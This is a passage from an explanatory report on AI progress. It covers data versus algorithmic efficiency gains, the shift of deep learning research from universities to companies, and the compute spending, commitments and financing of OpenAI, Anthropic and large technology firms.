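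At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. As in the ablations, this combined gain was much smaller than the product of the separate ones, which is 44-fold.

The result supports Millidge for small models and easy tests, but may not apply to the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so its training data matters more. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best filter becomes less strict as compute grows. For one large collection of web text, small training runs did best with only the top 3% of documents, while the predicted optimum at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP was the top 30%. For another collection, the predicted optimum at that scale was the top 10%.

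Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on model designs mattered less. Many improvements keep large training runs from failing or make them fit into memory, and comparing small runs does not measure these benefits.

Data still makes a clear difference in larger runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Nvidia of models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. By the rule $C \approx 6ND$, each run used about 5,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs. The average score on ten tests was 60.1 with the best of three datasets and 53.2 with the worst. This difference was larger than the gain from the new design the paper tested. However, all three datasets came out in 2024, so the difference does not measure progress over time.

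Better data and scale-dependent algorithms may explain different measurements. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate is based on how well models predict ordinary text. Training on mathematics problems or exam questions does little to improve that prediction, but it can raise benchmark scores a great deal. Millidge's explanation, better data, is therefore more convincing for recent estimates based on benchmarks. It also fits Anson Ho's observation that models' abilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms cannot explain.

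Some readers took the gap between 3,360 and 22,000, or the smaller gap in the earlier version, as a measure of how much data contributed. A co-author of Gundlach's paper rejected this reading in a forum discussion of Millidge's article, *most algorithmic progress is data progress*. The paper measures loss, and the co-author said it does not claim that data accounts for the gap or explains the improvement in abilities more broadly.

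### Retraining GPT-2 with modern methods

GPT-2 provides another way to compare the explanations, because hobbyists and researchers keep retraining models like it at lower cost. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on the original training run in 2019. In early 2026, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown:

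| Source of the saving | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Software that makes better use of the hardware | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |
| Product | 600× |

These numbers are guesses that Byrnes chose to fit the total, so they show only that the account is possible. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the rebalancing of model size and data, better learning algorithms have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Gains from software that uses chips more efficiently are limited because utilization can't exceed 100%. Figures that a commenter collected support this, with large training runs reaching 30% utilization in 2019, 46% in 2022 and about 40% in 2024.

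The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, tests the learning algorithms more directly. Contestants race to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, until its loss on a fixed dataset falls to 3.28. Everyone uses the same data and eight H100 chips, so better data and better chips cannot explain the gains.

According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, reports a further record of 81.2 seconds in May. METR attributes a 6.7-fold gain to ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries, a threefold gain to ideas they adapted, and a 1.6-fold gain to new inventions. Adopting a new library for the transformer's attention calculation made training 30% faster. Muon, one of the inventions,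 is a rule for adjusting weights that was later used in large models such as Kimi K2.

A 31-fold gain in under two years is far above the usual estimates, but the competition started from a simple copy of a 2019 design, and most of the early records came from adopting methods that researchers had already published. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and finds that the compute needed fell about 1.6-fold a year. Including gains from better data and better use of data raises the rate to about 2.2-fold a year. The data figure is uncertain because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and avoiding that repetition may have saved as much compute as improving the text. Gundlach estimates the effect of data quality alone at two- to fourfold over the period.

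Gundlach found similar gains in models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though the gains were slightly larger at the smaller size. This fits the finding that most improvements do not become more valuable with scale. These results cannot show how the transformer's advantage grows with scale, because the competition started with a transformer.

The speedrun also suggests that the earlier experiments missed some progress. At 1.6-fold a year, algorithmic gains would have totaled almost sevenfold between 2019 and 2023, compared with the 2.85-fold predicted from the experiments. The total since 2019, roughly 30-fold, is also well above Byrnes's estimate of less than tenfold. Part of the difference may come from tricks that work only in the competition, since contestants have refined a single small model for two years. Gundlach suspects this too, but thinks the experiments probably also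 left out some useful inventions.

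## How did large companies come to lead deep learning research?

University groups trained most of the large models in the early 2010s, but companies built 92% of the notable AI models of 2025. Companies took the lead by hiring many of the best-known researchers and by paying for computing power that universities could not afford. Universities still produce most AI papers, however, and companies keep more of their work secret than they did before ChatGPT.

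### From DNNresearch to ChatGPT

AlexNet ran on two graphics cards, so a university group could still afford to lead the field in 2012. Google had started a deep learning project called Google Brain the year before and wanted to hire the people behind the new results. In March 2013 it paid $44 million for DNNresearch, a company that consisted of Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever and had no product. According to BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, which cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese search company Baidu had also competed for it. Google offered computing power as well as money. Peter Norvig, then a research director there, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's.

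In December 2013 Facebook hired LeCun to head its own AI laboratory. Amazon had also set up a new AI laboratory, with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, for $400 million to $650 million, according to press reports. Braun (2014) wrote that companies had already invested heavily in the area, but not in this price range.

The companies then built tools for their new researchers. Google began using its own AI chips, called tensor processing units, in 2015. That year it also released TensorFlow, a free software framework that handles backpropagation and runs the calculations on GPUs or similar chips. Facebook followed with PyTorch. Both frameworks became widely used in universities, so academic work also came to depend on company software.

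OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges and the stated aim of working without needing a financial return. Sutskever left Google to help found it. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that capped investors' profits, explaining that it had to increase its spending on compute and staff rapidly. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later. OpenAI illustrates how the cost of large models favored companies, since even a well-funded nonprofit decided that donations would not be enough.

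OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, building it on the transformer, a Google invention. Google responded by merging Google Brain with DeepMind in April 2023. Google had once employed Sutskever, Hinton and future Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, but having this talent early did not give it a lasting lead. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (August 2026) reported that Google was trying to catch up for the second time in four years. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines, which three DeepMind engineers blamed on the company's failure to prioritize programming skills.

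### Four measures of the shift

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the change in a 2023 paper in the journal *Science*, which Eastwood, in *Study*, summarizes. These are its main results:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Largest AI models that came from companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Papers at leading conferences with a company author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
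| Time that companies held benchmark records, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |
| New AI PhDs who took jobs at companies | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |

The first measure covers the ten models with the most parameters each year, averaged over three years, so 96% means about 29 of the 30 models. This is strong evidence about who builds the largest models, but it does not show who invented the methods behind them or who builds the best models, since parameter count is only a rough guide to ability.

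The conference figure counts any paper with at least one company author, even if all the others work at universities, so it overstates how much of the research companies did themselves. Even by this count, most papers in 2020 had no company author. Companies were also doing AI research before the deep learning boom. They had authors on 22% of the papers in 2000, and LeCun developed his digit-reading networks at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T.

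For the third measure, Ahmed and colleagues looked at who held the record on 20 benchmarks. In sentiment analysis, which judges the emotional tone of a text, universities led 77% of the time until 2017 and never on their own after 2020. A Brookings follow-up, *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, reports that companies held 26% of the records in 2013 and 90% in 2022. These single-year figures are consistent with the 62% for the whole period before 2017 only if companies' share rose steeply soon after 2013. The measure counts every joint record as a success for industry and ignores how narrow a lead was.

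The PhD figures cover universities in North America, and some of the company jobs may not be in research. Boston's *AI in Academia*, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the share of new AI PhDs joining companies peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 63% in 2024, when 32% went to academia. The total number of new PhDs grew by 22% over the same period, so the number joining companies hardly changed and the additional graduates went to universities.

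Companies also hired eight times as many AI professors a year as in 2006. This ratio is a poor measure of how much universities lost, because few professors may have left in 2006. Some of those hired, including Hinton, also kept a university post. But each departure can have a lasting effect, and Ahmed points out that it leaves fewer people to train the next generation of researchers.

### The compute divide

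Ahmed and colleagues found that in 2021, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than universities'. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) compared the training compute of 650 notable models. They defined a model as large if it was in the top quarter by compute among models from the same period. Universities built about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company researchers built 81% of the large models in 2022.

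These shares are more reliable than a simple count of famous models because Besiroglu and colleagues left out models that qualified only by being widely used. Including those models would favor companies, since universities mostly do not have customers.

They also compared the hardware reported in 2021 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. On average, teams with company researchers reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. About 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team, while some other industry teams had no more than a typical university group. The gap was greatest for language and image-generation models. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. The largest such model from a university-led team, a network for protein sequences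 called ProtT5-XXL, used less than 1% of the compute of the largest company model, even though the team had access to a US national laboratory's supercomputers.

Money is the most obvious cause. Brookings notes that US government agencies outside defense budgeted $1.5 billion for AI in 2021, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. In Canada, academic demand for GPUs on the national computing platform grew 25-fold from 2013, and the platform could meet only 20% of it in recent years.

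Besiroglu and colleagues add two practical reasons. Running thousands of chips together takes dedicated engineers, whereas PhD students usually work alone or in small groups. Many leading company laboratories also belong to cloud providers or work closely with them, so they can get computing time cheaply or for free.

Academics may also have chosen different questions, since small improvements in a well-studied area can be worth a lot to a company but offer a scientist little new insight. Across 25 areas of machine learning, universities lost the most ground where papers increasingly mentioned GPUs, scale and similar terms. This fits the view that costs pushed universities out, but the pattern was especially clear in language processing and translation, which companies also had commercial reasons to pursue. The correlation therefore cannot separate the two explanations.

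Many academics began studying models that companies had released. The number of NeurIPS papers that used or examined Google's BERT and its relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, or about 3% of that year's papers. University researchers could do this work without training a large model themselves, but it gave companies more influence over what those researchers studied.

In many other fields, universities do the basic research and companies turn it into products. Pharmaceutical research, for example, is split roughly evenly between the public and private sectors. Thompson told Eastwood that AI is harder to divide this way because new functions have to be built on top of an entire existing model. The transformer was basic research, yet Google put it to use almost immediately.

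### Who builds notable models now

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found that companies' share of notable models rose from 60% in 2023 to nearly 90% in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models for 2025. Companies built 87 of them, companies and universities together built five, and universities alone built one. Both reports draw on Epoch AI's model database.

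The database's definitions make the companies' lead look larger than it is. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, a model can now qualify as notable by having over a million monthly users or by costing over $1 million to train. Few university models could meet either criterion. A model also counts as a joint project only if at least 30% of its authors come from each side, so a team in which one author in four is an academic counts as a company team. Universities therefore contribute more than one model in 95, although no plausible correction would put them back in the lead.

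A few companies account for much of the total. Google has built 191 notable models since 2014, more than Meta (86) and OpenAI (59) combined. In 2025, OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11.

US organizations contributed to 50 of the 2025 models and Chinese ones to 30. Besiroglu and colleagues had noted that Chinese research institutes produced many of the large models built outside industry, and suggested the compute divide might be smaller in China because its state-backed laboratories received so much support. By 2025, however, companies were prominent in China too. DeepSeek built four notable models, as many as Tsinghua University, and ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai built three each.

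Almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best US models are closed, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The Decoder cites an Epoch AI analysis in which Chinese models trailed US ones by seven months on average, with a gap of four to 14 months since 2023. Epoch AI later found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026, which is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

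Open weights let universities work with models only months behind the best, but they do not show how developers made them. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came without training code, and only four had training code under an open-source license.

### Who writes the papers

According to Stanford HAI, universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and companies produced 11.5%. The company share is far below the 38% in the *Science* paper, which covered only leading conferences and counted every paper with a company co-author.

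Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, sorted about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 by their authors' employers. They could not classify about a third of the papers automatically, so they checked 50 of these from each year by hand. If the unclassified papers divide in the same proportions as the samples, about 35% of all papers had a company author in 2021 and 36% in 2025. The samples are small, but there is no sign that companies' share of papers grew along with their share of models.

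Maganur and Kejriwal also tested whether academics and company researchers work together less than chance would predict. If $p_A$ is the share of authors in academia, $p_I$ the share in industry, and $k$ the number of authors on a paper, a randomly assembled team includes both groups with probability

$$1 - p_A^{\,k} - p_I^{\,k}$$

If co-authors were chosen at random from a pool of 80% academics and 20% company researchers, 67% of five-person teams would include both. The actual number of mixed papers was well below the random level in all the main areas of AI. Maganur and Kejriwal see this as a sign of a continuing divide between the sectors. The evidence is weak, because people mostly write papers with colleagues from their own institution, so two groups of universities would probably also mix less than chance predicts.

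### Why companies published, and why they stopped

Companies had good reasons to publish when deep learning was new. Researchers who came from universities wanted to keep building their scientific reputations, and a laboratory with well-known papers could recruit more of them. Besiroglu and colleagues list other benefits. Publishing a method can stop a competitor from patenting it, and it advertises a company's skills to investors and customers. Free software attracts outsiders who find errors and suggest improvements, and new employees already know how to use it.

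Companies' papers were influential. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites a finding that AI articles involving companies received about twice as many citations as others. But companies were less open than universities. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, Besiroglu and colleagues found that 81% of all-academic teams released their code, and estimated that the rate for all-company teams was about 32 percentage points lower. The sample is small, but the difference is statistically significant.

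Companies had more to lose by publishing once their research led directly to valuable products. Google's 2017 paper on the transformer helped OpenAI build ChatGPT, which threatened Google's business. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety.

DeepMind also became more secretive. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a Financial Times report that the laboratory delays "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and that researchers often have to persuade several colleagues before they can publish. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. According to Berkowitz, in *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that researchers learn early on from the rules what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a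 year. Both accounts can be true, since a laboratory can publish many papers while holding back the few that would most help its competitors.

Citation counts also suggest that companies have become less open. According to Stanford HAI, the number of papers from companies among each year's 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. The six exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, and Google contributed to seven of the 100 that year, so the fall is mainly evidence about papers that companies wrote by themselves. The 2024 ranking may also change as citations accumulate.

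Companies that are behind have more reason to share their models. Free weights can attract users to a developer that few customers would otherwise try, and the developer gives away less because stronger models already exist. This may help explain why Chinese companies release so many open-weight models. The strategy is expensive, and so far the six leading Chinese AI companies earn only about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI.

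## How much do companies spend on AI research, and on what?

Five large technology companies spent $557 billion on data centers, chips and other lasting assets in the first nine months of 2026. AI research is only part of this, and the companies do not report how much. Research spending is easier to assess at OpenAI, which spent about $9 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, and at Anthropic, which spent about $4 billion. Their total computing costs are growing three- to fourfold a year, and their revenue has so far grown about as fast. Both companies have made large commitments that depend on further growth.

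### Four figures that are easy to confuse

"Research spending" can mean any of four amounts:

- Research and development (R&D) expense is what a company charges against a year's income for developing its products, mostly salaries and the use of equipment. Large companies usually report one total for all their products, so it includes work that has nothing to do with AI.
- Capital expenditure is what a company spends in a year on lasting assets such as data centers and chips, whether researchers or customers use them.
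- A compute bill is what a laboratory pays for computing of every kind, including answering users' questions.
- The cost of a final training run covers only the computing that produced one finished model.

Capital expenditure and R&D expense overlap. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips, expects them to last five years, and gives a quarter of them to its researchers. Its capital expenditure rises by $10 billion in the first year, while its R&D expense rises by $0.5 billion in each of the five years as the chips lose value. Adding the two figures would count the researchers' chips twice.

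OpenAI's total costs and compute bill for 2025 show how far apart the two amounts can be. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's total costs, which became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports for the compute bill.

| OpenAI, 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| All costs | $34 billion |
| Compute bill | $16 billion |
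| Computing for research and training (projected) | about $9 billion |
| Final training run of GPT-4.5 | about $0.4 billion |

The last row is a rough estimate. GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million by Cottier and colleagues' method. GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much training compute, which would cost about $400 million at the same price per unit of compute. OpenAI probably did most of that training in 2024, when it spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training. Even if the final run cost twice the estimate, it accounted for less than a fifth of that spending. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts, smaller models and other training.

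OpenAI's capital expenditure is a poor measure of its research spending because the company rents most of its hardware. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. Microsoft records its server purchases as capital expenditure and OpenAI records the rent as an expense, so adding the two companies' figures would count the same servers twice.

### What the largest technology companies spend

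Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026, an annual rate of about $740 billion, according to a Reuters analysis summarized in Ghosts in the Machine's *Big Tech Spent $557BN. It Made $543BN* (2026). Their businesses generated $542.9 billion in cash over the same period, less than their capital expenditure for the first time in data going back to 2011.

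The large cloud companies' capital expenditure has risen steeply but fairly steadily. It was $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about four times the level when GPT-4 came out in 2023, according to the June 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*. In May, Epoch AI estimated that it was growing by about 70% a year.

Some of this money pays for future capacity, such as data center leases and power contracts, and some for maintaining existing systems, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). The AI chips it buys also support many activities besides research. Google has said that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and companies that use Google's Gemini models. DeepMind shares the other half with products such as recommendation systems. In mid-2025,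 outsiders estimated that Meta split its computing power about equally between advanced AI models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements, though Meta has since given more priority to the models.

Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work, including serving its models to users, takes slightly under half of Google's AI computing power. If DeepMind divides its computing as OpenAI does, with a little over half for research and training, research on Google's most advanced models uses about a quarter of the company's AI computing. This is only an illustration, but it shows why counting all capital expenditure as research would greatly overstate research spending.

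R&D expense can overstate or understate what a company spends on AI research. It includes the pay of engineers who work on unrelated products, but leaves out most of the cost of newly bought chips until later years.

Public funding is much smaller. Brookings counted $1.5 billion for AI at US government agencies outside defense in 2021, less than the five companies' capital expenditure in a single day of 2026. Anthropic's $4.1 billion for research and training computing in 2025 is a fairer comparison, and it is still almost three times as much. The years differ, and the public figure omits military research and other countries' programs. Governments also pay to educate many researchers whom companies later hire, a cost that AI budgets don't include.

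### What OpenAI and Anthropic buy

According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. For comparison, the cost of the largest single training runs has grown an estimated 2.4 to 3.5 times a year.

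OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than its spending because chips have improved. The data centers it rents had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that computing power grew about fourfold a year.

The available figures for 2025 separate research and training from serving users. Anthropic's figures come from Epoch AI's breakdown of projections that The Information reported in December 2025. OpenAI's second row is the total bill minus research and training.

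| Computing costs in 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | about $9 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Serving users | about $7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Research and training as a share of both | 56% | 60% |

The split looks similar, but the two companies account for sales through cloud companies differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that when cloud companies sold access to OpenAI's models before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the computing. Anthropic records all the revenue from these sales and pays for the computing. Epoch AI estimates that including Microsoft's computers would raise OpenAI's computing total by around 25%. If costs rose in proportion, research and training would fall to about 45% of OpenAI's total.

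Neither set of accounts separates experiments from final training runs. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that the public should know how laboratories allocate their computing, and it has started to report its own allocation. Research spending is also becoming harder to separate from the spending on serving customers, because researchers now use large numbers of AI agents to write code. Serving a model to a company's own researchers is research spending, but it is technically the same process as serving a customer. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

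### Anthropic's losses and commitments

Anthropic published detailed accounts in late 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the November 2 filing, which added third-quarter figures. The first-quarter figures here are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
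|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $6.4 billion | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching program. The short-term contracts made up about half of the compute bill, and Anthropic says they cost significantly more than comparable long-term ones. One expensive contract may be with SpaceX, which now owns xAI. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

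Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion for the quarter and about $104 billion for the first nine months. Almost all of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed those investors, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash left the company. The nine-month operating loss of about $1.3 billion is a much better measure of how its costs compare with its sales.

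Future commitments are the greater financial risk. Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Rijo describes the commitments as running over the next two decades, but some of the largest contracts are much shorter, so the yearly cost will be higher in the first decade. Spread evenly over the two decades, the commitments would cost about $45 billion a year, only a little more than Anthropic already pays for computing.

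Most of these contracts are with cloud companies and chip suppliers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, listed the amounts in an October draft, when the total was still about $750 billion. Google's cloud business accounted for $111 billion, Amazon's for $110 billion, Microsoft's for $31 billion, and chips from Broadcom for more than $160 billion. Google's share has since risen to $121.3 billion. The weakness of this arrangement, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, is that Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time.

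### Why most AI compute lies outside the leading laboratories

In 2025 the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates in millions of Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent computing power. DeepMind's range comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*.

| Developer | Computing power at the end of 2025 |
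|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1–2.5 million |
| Meta's AI laboratory | about 1 million |
| World total in operation | 12–16 million |

The total number of chips running worldwide is uncertain because chips take time to install after they are sold. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If installation took three months, about 16 million were running, and if it took six, about 12 million were. With the lower total, the five developers could have had about half.

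The remaining computing power has many uses. Google owned about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold and rented much of it to customers. Recommendation systems also use a lot of computing power, since the programs that order posts on Instagram are big transformers. Smaller developers train their own language models, and many companies run open-weight ones. Others generate images and sound or work on biology and robotics. ChatGPT started the rush to build data centers, which serve a much wider market.

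This leaves OpenAI and Anthropic room to grow faster than the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two companies start with 20% of all AI computing power and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could only grow as fast as the total. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, even with better chips.

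### How companies raise the money

Large technology companies have paid for most of their data centers with profits from older businesses such as advertising and software. To keep doing so, they have reduced payments to shareholders. The five companies Reuters analyzed cut their share buybacks by 83%, and Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in the first nine months of 2026.

Newer laboratories rely more on selling shares. By October, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Linford reports in *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny* (2026) that the company then raised another $81 billion in its public share sale in November. The offer price was about $83, above the range of $70 to $78 in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the shares closed their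 first day 17% higher. By contrast, an OpenAI funding round with a target of $30 billion fell well short, according to Rike and Buchanan's *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (2026).

Some investors in AI companies are also their suppliers. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Part of Amazon's money will return to Amazon as revenue. Critics call such deals circular because they can make demand look stronger than it is. But Anthropic's commitment is at least three times Amazon's total investment, so most of the money must come from customers or other investors.

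Debt lets a laboratory use hardware that it could not afford to buy. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) follows nearly $50 billion of loans for Anthropic's expansion. The largest deal, worth $34.5 billion, works as follows:

1. A company set up for this purpose borrows from investment funds and banks as the equipment arrives.
2. It buys over a gigawatt of computer systems with Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
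3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. It then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion of unprotected debt pays 8.5%. The difference saves up to $660 million a year on the $24 billion at the lower rate. Broadcom's promise explains only part of that saving, because the protected lenders also have the first claim on the money if the borrower defaults.

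Loans of about $15.2 billion pay for the data centers that will house Anthropic's hardware. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings from their developers and provides the space to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the next limit on computing growth. Lenders provided much of this money when Anthropic was far smaller, which is good evidence that they would lend more now. But they made only 13% of the hardware loan on Anthropic's credit without a guarantee, and the guarantees depend on companies that earn money from AI. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic might miss payments just as used chips lost value and Broadcom's own sales declined.

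### What could stop the spending

Borrowing already concerns regulators and credit analysts. In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that it was adding to the risks in the global financial system. In the deals that Epoch AI describes, if Anthropic stopped paying for its data centers, Fluidstack might be unable to pay its rent, and Google and the lenders could then bear the loss. At the end of October, the rating agency S&P gave Meta's credit a negative outlook. S&P expected Meta's spending to exceed its cash income by $39 billion in 2026 and $71 billion in 2027. Meta disagreed with S&P's view of how much money AI would earn.

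Smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips may be more vulnerable because they lack the older businesses that support Google or Microsoft. Azhar (2026), in *Madness and mayhem*, calls them "the weak link", even though he expects AI spending to keep rising.

The scale of the spending could also limit its growth. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital expenditure on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If it grew 70% a year, it would reach nearly $5 trillion three years later. Epoch AI doubts that such growth could continue for long unless AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

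The best argument that the spending can continue is how fast revenue has grown. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion a year by August 2026. Azhar estimates that the whole AI industry's revenue is running at $345 billion a year, 4.2 times the rate a year earlier.

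AI revenue therefore doesn't have to match capital expenditure yet. If AI revenue kept growing 4.2-fold a year and the five companies' capital expenditure grew 70% a year, revenue would exceed capital expenditure within a year. If revenue only doubled each year, it would take almost five years. The comparison is rough because the five companies also spend on things other than AI, and other companies buy AI chips too.

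Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million between the two quarters. Even so, growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year, slightly faster than Anthropic's compute spending is growing. If revenue growth slowed to 30% a quarter while compute spending kept quadrupling every year, compute spending would rise from almost 60% of revenue to more than 100% within two years.

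## Did corporate spending speed up progress?

Corporate spending very probably sped up progress, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If companies had kept training budgets at their 2020 level, a model as good as GPT-4 might have arrived two to eight years later, depending on how much the development of better algorithms relies on large training runs. Companies also spent more because AI was improving, so the fact that spending and abilities rose together does not show which caused the other. Estimates of how much additional research effort achieves are too imprecise to settle the matter.

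### What the money bought

Judging whether corporate spending sped up progress requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if technology companies had spent less on AI after 2012, while universities, governments and graphics card makers carried on as before. Nobody can observe that alternative, but one can ask what companies paid for and how much of it would have existed anyway.

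| Spending on | Sign that it mattered | What would probably have existed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Larger budgets account for about three quarters of the growth in training compute since 2018 | The quarter that came from cheaper chips |
| Salaries | Almost 70% of new AI PhDs in North America joined companies in 2020 | Much of these people's research, at universities |
| Data | Newer public datasets cut the compute that small models needed 12-fold in six years | Academic collections such as ImageNet |
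| Chips | A dollar buys about 49% more computing power each year | Graphics cards for video games |
| Shared software | TensorFlow and PyTorch spread to most universities | The tools that AlexNet used before either existed |

Salaries are the hardest item to judge, because hiring a professor doesn't add a researcher to the field. The hire speeds up progress only if the professor achieves more at the company than at the university. Access to far more computing power makes that likely, but there are losses too. Brookings cites evidence that companies' hiring of AI professors reduced the number of start-ups founded nearby. When researchers are scarce, part of the extra money also raises pay for the same people.

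Some of the companies' advantages came from their other products rather than from research spending. WhatsApp users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and large internet companies would have collected such data even without AI laboratories.

### A rough estimate from training compute

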